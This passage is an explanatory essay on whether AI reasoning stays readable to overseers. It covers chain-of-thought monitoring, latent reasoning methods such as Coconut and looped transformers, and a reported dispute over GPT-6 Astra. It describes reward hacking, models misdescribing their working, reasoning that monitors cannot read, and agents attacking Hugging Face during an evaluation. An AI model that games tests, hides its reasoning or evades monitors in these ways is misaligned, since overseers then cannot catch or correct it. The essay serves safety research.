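Decoding a vector into two languages is an easier check, but a weak one. If the versions disagree, at least one is wrong, but both could lack a detail that is missing from the vector. A decoder writing in French also has to choose between *fleuve* (a river that flows into the sea) and *rivière* (one that flows into another river), even if the vector doesn't distinguish them. To test whether the vector keeps the distinction, an inspector could encode pairs of French sentences that differ only in that word and check whether the decoder returns the right one each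 time. To find out whether the model uses the distinction, the inspector would have to give it each vector in turn and check whether a story that follows the river is more likely to reach the sea when the vector came from the *fleuve* sentence.

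## What happens to oversight when reasoning is no longer written out?

A chain of thought is written in words, so unlike a hidden state, it can be read without special tools by a person, or by another model on their behalf. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a language model check the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking as it wrote code. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, even when the reader was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini.

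### Why long reasoning passes through text

In an ordinary model, each layer can use only results from lower layers, at the same position or earlier ones. A result that forms at layer 30 can affect layer 31 at later positions, but it can get back to layer 5 only through a token that the model outputs and then takes as input.

Suppose a model has 40 layers and each can carry out one dependent step. A calculation of 300 such steps takes eight runs, so the model must write at least seven tokens before the answer. Real calculations don't divide so neatly, but a long enough one still requires the model to write intermediate text. Korbak (2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*) gives two reasons why monitoring works: this requirement, and the difficulty models have keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to.

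A token also has little room for information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, one token can carry at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits

while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can nominally carry

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

or nearly 4,000 times as much. That is only an upper bound. To use it all, later layers would have to respond differently to two states that differ in the last bit of one number, and SONAR's fragile vectors showed how easily small errors can destroy information. The comparison also exaggerates how little an ordinary model can carry forward, since attention gives later positions access to much of what earlier positions computed. The narrow passage is the one from the top of the network back to the bottom.

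### Coconut: feeding a hidden state back in

Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that passage for part of the reasoning. Their method, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), works like this:

1. The model reads a question and a marker that starts the hidden phase.
2. It takes the hidden state from the last layer and uses it directly as the input at the next position, without choosing a token.
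3. It repeats this a fixed number of times.
4. A second marker ends the hidden phase, and the model writes its answer.

In a 40-layer model, three hidden steps would allow 160 layers of computation in a row without a word of text.

Nobody can write out examples of good hidden steps for a model to imitate, so Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and replaced the steps with hidden ones in stages, beginning with the first. During training, they scored the model only on the text that remained. They used GPT-2, a small, old model, on school maths and two sets of logic puzzles. In ProsQA, the harder set, the model must find a path through interlinked statements about invented categories.

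| | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8k) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Easier logic (ProntoQA) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Harder logic (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to the model's ability to blend several routes in a hidden state, whereas a written step commits it to one. When they made the model switch to text partway through, it divided its probability among several next steps, and the probability was more concentrated after more hidden steps. In the Large Concept Model, a vector halfway between two sentences was a mistake because the decoder had to turn it into words. A blend may be useful in Coconut because the model can choose a route later.

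On maths, though, hidden steps did clearly worse than written ones.

### Recurrent depth: running the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Take an invented model with 10 entry layers, 20 repeated layers and 10 exit layers. The number of layer passes per token is

10 + 20 × loops + 10

| Loops | Layer passes per token | Tokens needed before the answer in the 300-step calculation |
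|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 4 |
| 3 | 80 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 2 |

With four loops, the model has the depth of a 100-layer network but stores the parameters of only 40 layers. An overseer would have two intermediate tokens to read instead of seven.

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model this way. It has two entry layers, four repeated layers and two exit layers, so 32 loops give 132 layer passes. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that users can choose how many to run afterwards. Extra loops soon stopped helping on easier tests but helped for longer on school maths.

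A looped model can still produce a chain of thought because, unlike Coconut in its hidden phase, it writes a token at the end of every run. How much overseers lose depends on how much reasoning the model no longer needs to write out.

### Can anyone decode the hidden steps?

The early signs from Coconut were encouraging. In one problem, the model had to work out how far a man runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times. When Hao and colleagues decoded the first hidden step into tokens, they got "180" and "9". Both are sensible intermediate results, since 3 × 60 = 180 and 3 × 3 = 9. But this is one easy problem, and numbers are easier to recognise than a plan or a motive.

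Recurrent-depth models have been harder to decode. Geiping and colleagues tracked hidden states from loop to loop and found that many settled down, while some, including states for certain digits, moved in repeating orbits. The orbits don't show what the model is calculating.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for the calculation in the same model. If the loops replaced written steps, an intermediate result should rank first in the readout before the final answer does. They found limited evidence of this in arithmetic problems. Their readings also depended heavily on which repeated layer they examined and which decoding method they used. Adding loops improved performance only slightly, and the model did much worse than models that wrote out their steps.

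A less alarming explanation for some of these failures is that the hidden steps contain little reasoning to find. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) disturbed Coconut's hidden steps and found little effect on the answers. It concludes that the steps act mostly as placeholders and that the model relies on shortcuts in the questions. If so, Coconut is a poor guide to how a large model would use hidden steps that it needed.

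### The case for keeping reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak and researchers from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that systems which "think" in human language offer a rare chance to catch an intent to misbehave. The chance is fragile because it depends on choices developers make for other reasons; a company might adopt hidden reasoning to make its model cheaper or more capable. The paper recommends more research into how to monitor written reasoning and how to preserve the ability to do so.

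OpenAI's approach has been to train models on the results of their reasoning without rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that a model trained this way has no direct incentive to keep a bad motive out of its chain of thought.

Written reasoning has already helped people understand an AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, much of what people know about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought.

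Measuring monitorability requires cases in which the truth is known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test:

- Researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and a monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer.
- They set a problem with few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- They check the output for some property, such as cheating on an impossible coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

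The score combines two rates, which amounts to multiplying them:

score = share of true cases caught × share of false cases cleared

A monitor that flagged everything would catch every true case but clear none of the false ones, so it would score zero. One that caught 80% of the true cases and cleared 90% of the false ones would score 0.72. In these tests, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and monitors that had access to the reasoning did much better than those that had access only to actions.

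Written reasoning has never been a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* itself says that monitoring misses some misbehaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added two numbers, and one of the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested solved some school maths problems without first writing out any reasoning.

These examples show that a model can leave out its working on easy tasks. They are much weaker evidence about tasks too long to do between tokens, where the model has to write out at least some of its working. An incomplete record can still be enough to catch a complicated plan. But the limit on how much a model can do between tokens isn't fixed. In the invented model, four loops raise it from 40 dependent steps to 100, and everything below the limit can go unwritten.

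Schulz (2025) turns this into a two-part safety case. A developer would first show that a model has no dangerous capabilities when it can't use its chain of thought, and then that monitors can detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought makes possible. Hidden reasoning makes the first part harder to show, because it increases what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

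Preserving readable reasoning also takes more computation. Inc. Russia, summarizing OpenAI's research, says that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor, but a company that handles millions of requests has a strong reason to save computation by choosing the short chain.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

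In September 2026, just before OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the claim to an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

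Pachocki answered on social media that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim takes this to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 could do little reasoning in one run. When he asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the post.

The figure neither confirms nor rules out recurrent depth. If GPT-4 had been the invented model with its 40 layers, three loops would give 80 passes, twice as many, but an ordinary 80-layer model would fit the figure just as well. Outsiders also can't convert the figure into a number of layers, because OpenAI hasn't published how many GPT-4 has.

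Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping so that the reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later. Six days after the release, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, was still referring to "architecture rumors".

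OpenAI's own documents are less specific. Neither the *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, nor Pachocki's essay mentions recurrent depth. The summary of *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) says that "some architectural changes" and better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

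| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An unnamed source, and OpenAI researchers' reported remarks about limiting it |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| Some architectural changes help models reason without writing | OpenAI's November study |
| Recurrent depth made Astra harder to monitor | An inference, which Understanding AI considers likely |

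OpenAI says Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because its reasoning was shorter and less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reports a further decline in monitorability in some tests. OpenAI also says it has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

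The UK AI Security Institute measured how much Astra can do without written reasoning, using competition maths problems rated by how long they take people. Astra could solve half of the problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

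Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, it makes "a factor of two" less reassuring. Minutes of human effort don't correspond to layers, and a better-trained model can do more with the same depth. A limit on depth therefore doesn't by itself limit how much a model can work out without writing out its reasoning.

It also doesn't establish the cause. Pachocki's essay gives three reasons why monitoring is becoming less reliable: models mix their reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter even without that reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Korbak, then at OpenAI, also blamed rising intelligence rather than architecture. The November study suggests that architecture can contribute too. OpenAI could measure how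 much it contributed in Astra by training two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without, and comparing what they can solve without writing out their reasoning.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. If a little looping works well, other companies may copy it and use more. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says that some people read too much into the news, but that the decline in monitoring is itself alarming. That seems about right, since the reported change is modest but companies would have the same commercial reasons to make further changes.

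Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers. In an open letter, they said that companies that rely on monitorability should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. According to Understanding AI, Korbak believes he lost his job for raising such concerns, while OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to speaking out.

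### Is the concern about language at all?

Hashim uses the word "neuralese" for reasoning in a form that people can't reliably understand. Such reasoning isn't necessarily neutral between languages, though the word sounds like the name of a language or an interlingua that models invented. Looping a model's layers doesn't make its hidden states any more neutral. If a model leans towards English in its middle layers, as many do, it may well do so on every loop. Coconut's hidden steps replaced written English ones, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be neutral either.

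Written reasoning can be language-neutral and still easy to read. Anyone who knows arithmetic can check the line "3 × 3 × 60 = 540", whatever language they speak. An overseer who can't read Telugu can have reasoning in Telugu translated, so neither kind of reasoning creates the problem that worried Greenblatt.

A model's written reasoning can also become hard to follow while still in English. Schulz distinguishes neuralese from encoded reasoning, in which the model still writes but people can't follow it, for example because its language has drifted from ordinary usage. The UK AI Security Institute found a mild case in Astra, which writes in a compressed style. The institute could generally understand the reasoning, but a larger share of the phrases had no clear meaning than in earlier models.

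Hidden reasoning might be more neutral than written reasoning, because the model doesn't have to choose words at each step. The multilingual test by Bashir and colleagues hints at this, since models that kept their steps hidden had an advantage in languages they knew poorly. But a higher score doesn't show what form the steps took. A model could get the same benefit in Urdu, for example, by doing its hidden work in something close to English and so avoiding having to write its steps in Urdu.

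Activation patching could help tell these apart. Researchers could give a model the same kind of problem in Urdu and French, copy a hidden step from the Urdu run into the French one, and see whether the model answers in French using the Urdu problem's numbers. If it did, the step would carry content that works across languages. They could repeat the test with steps from English runs. If those worked much better than the Urdu ones, even for problems the model solves equally well in English and Urdu, the shared form would probably lean towards English.

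Language neutrality would help oversight, because a detector trained on hidden steps from English problems would be more likely to work on Urdu ones. The detector would still have to work on every loop, though, and the results of Lu, Yang and colleagues suggest that a method for reading hidden steps may work on one of the repeated layers but fail on the next.
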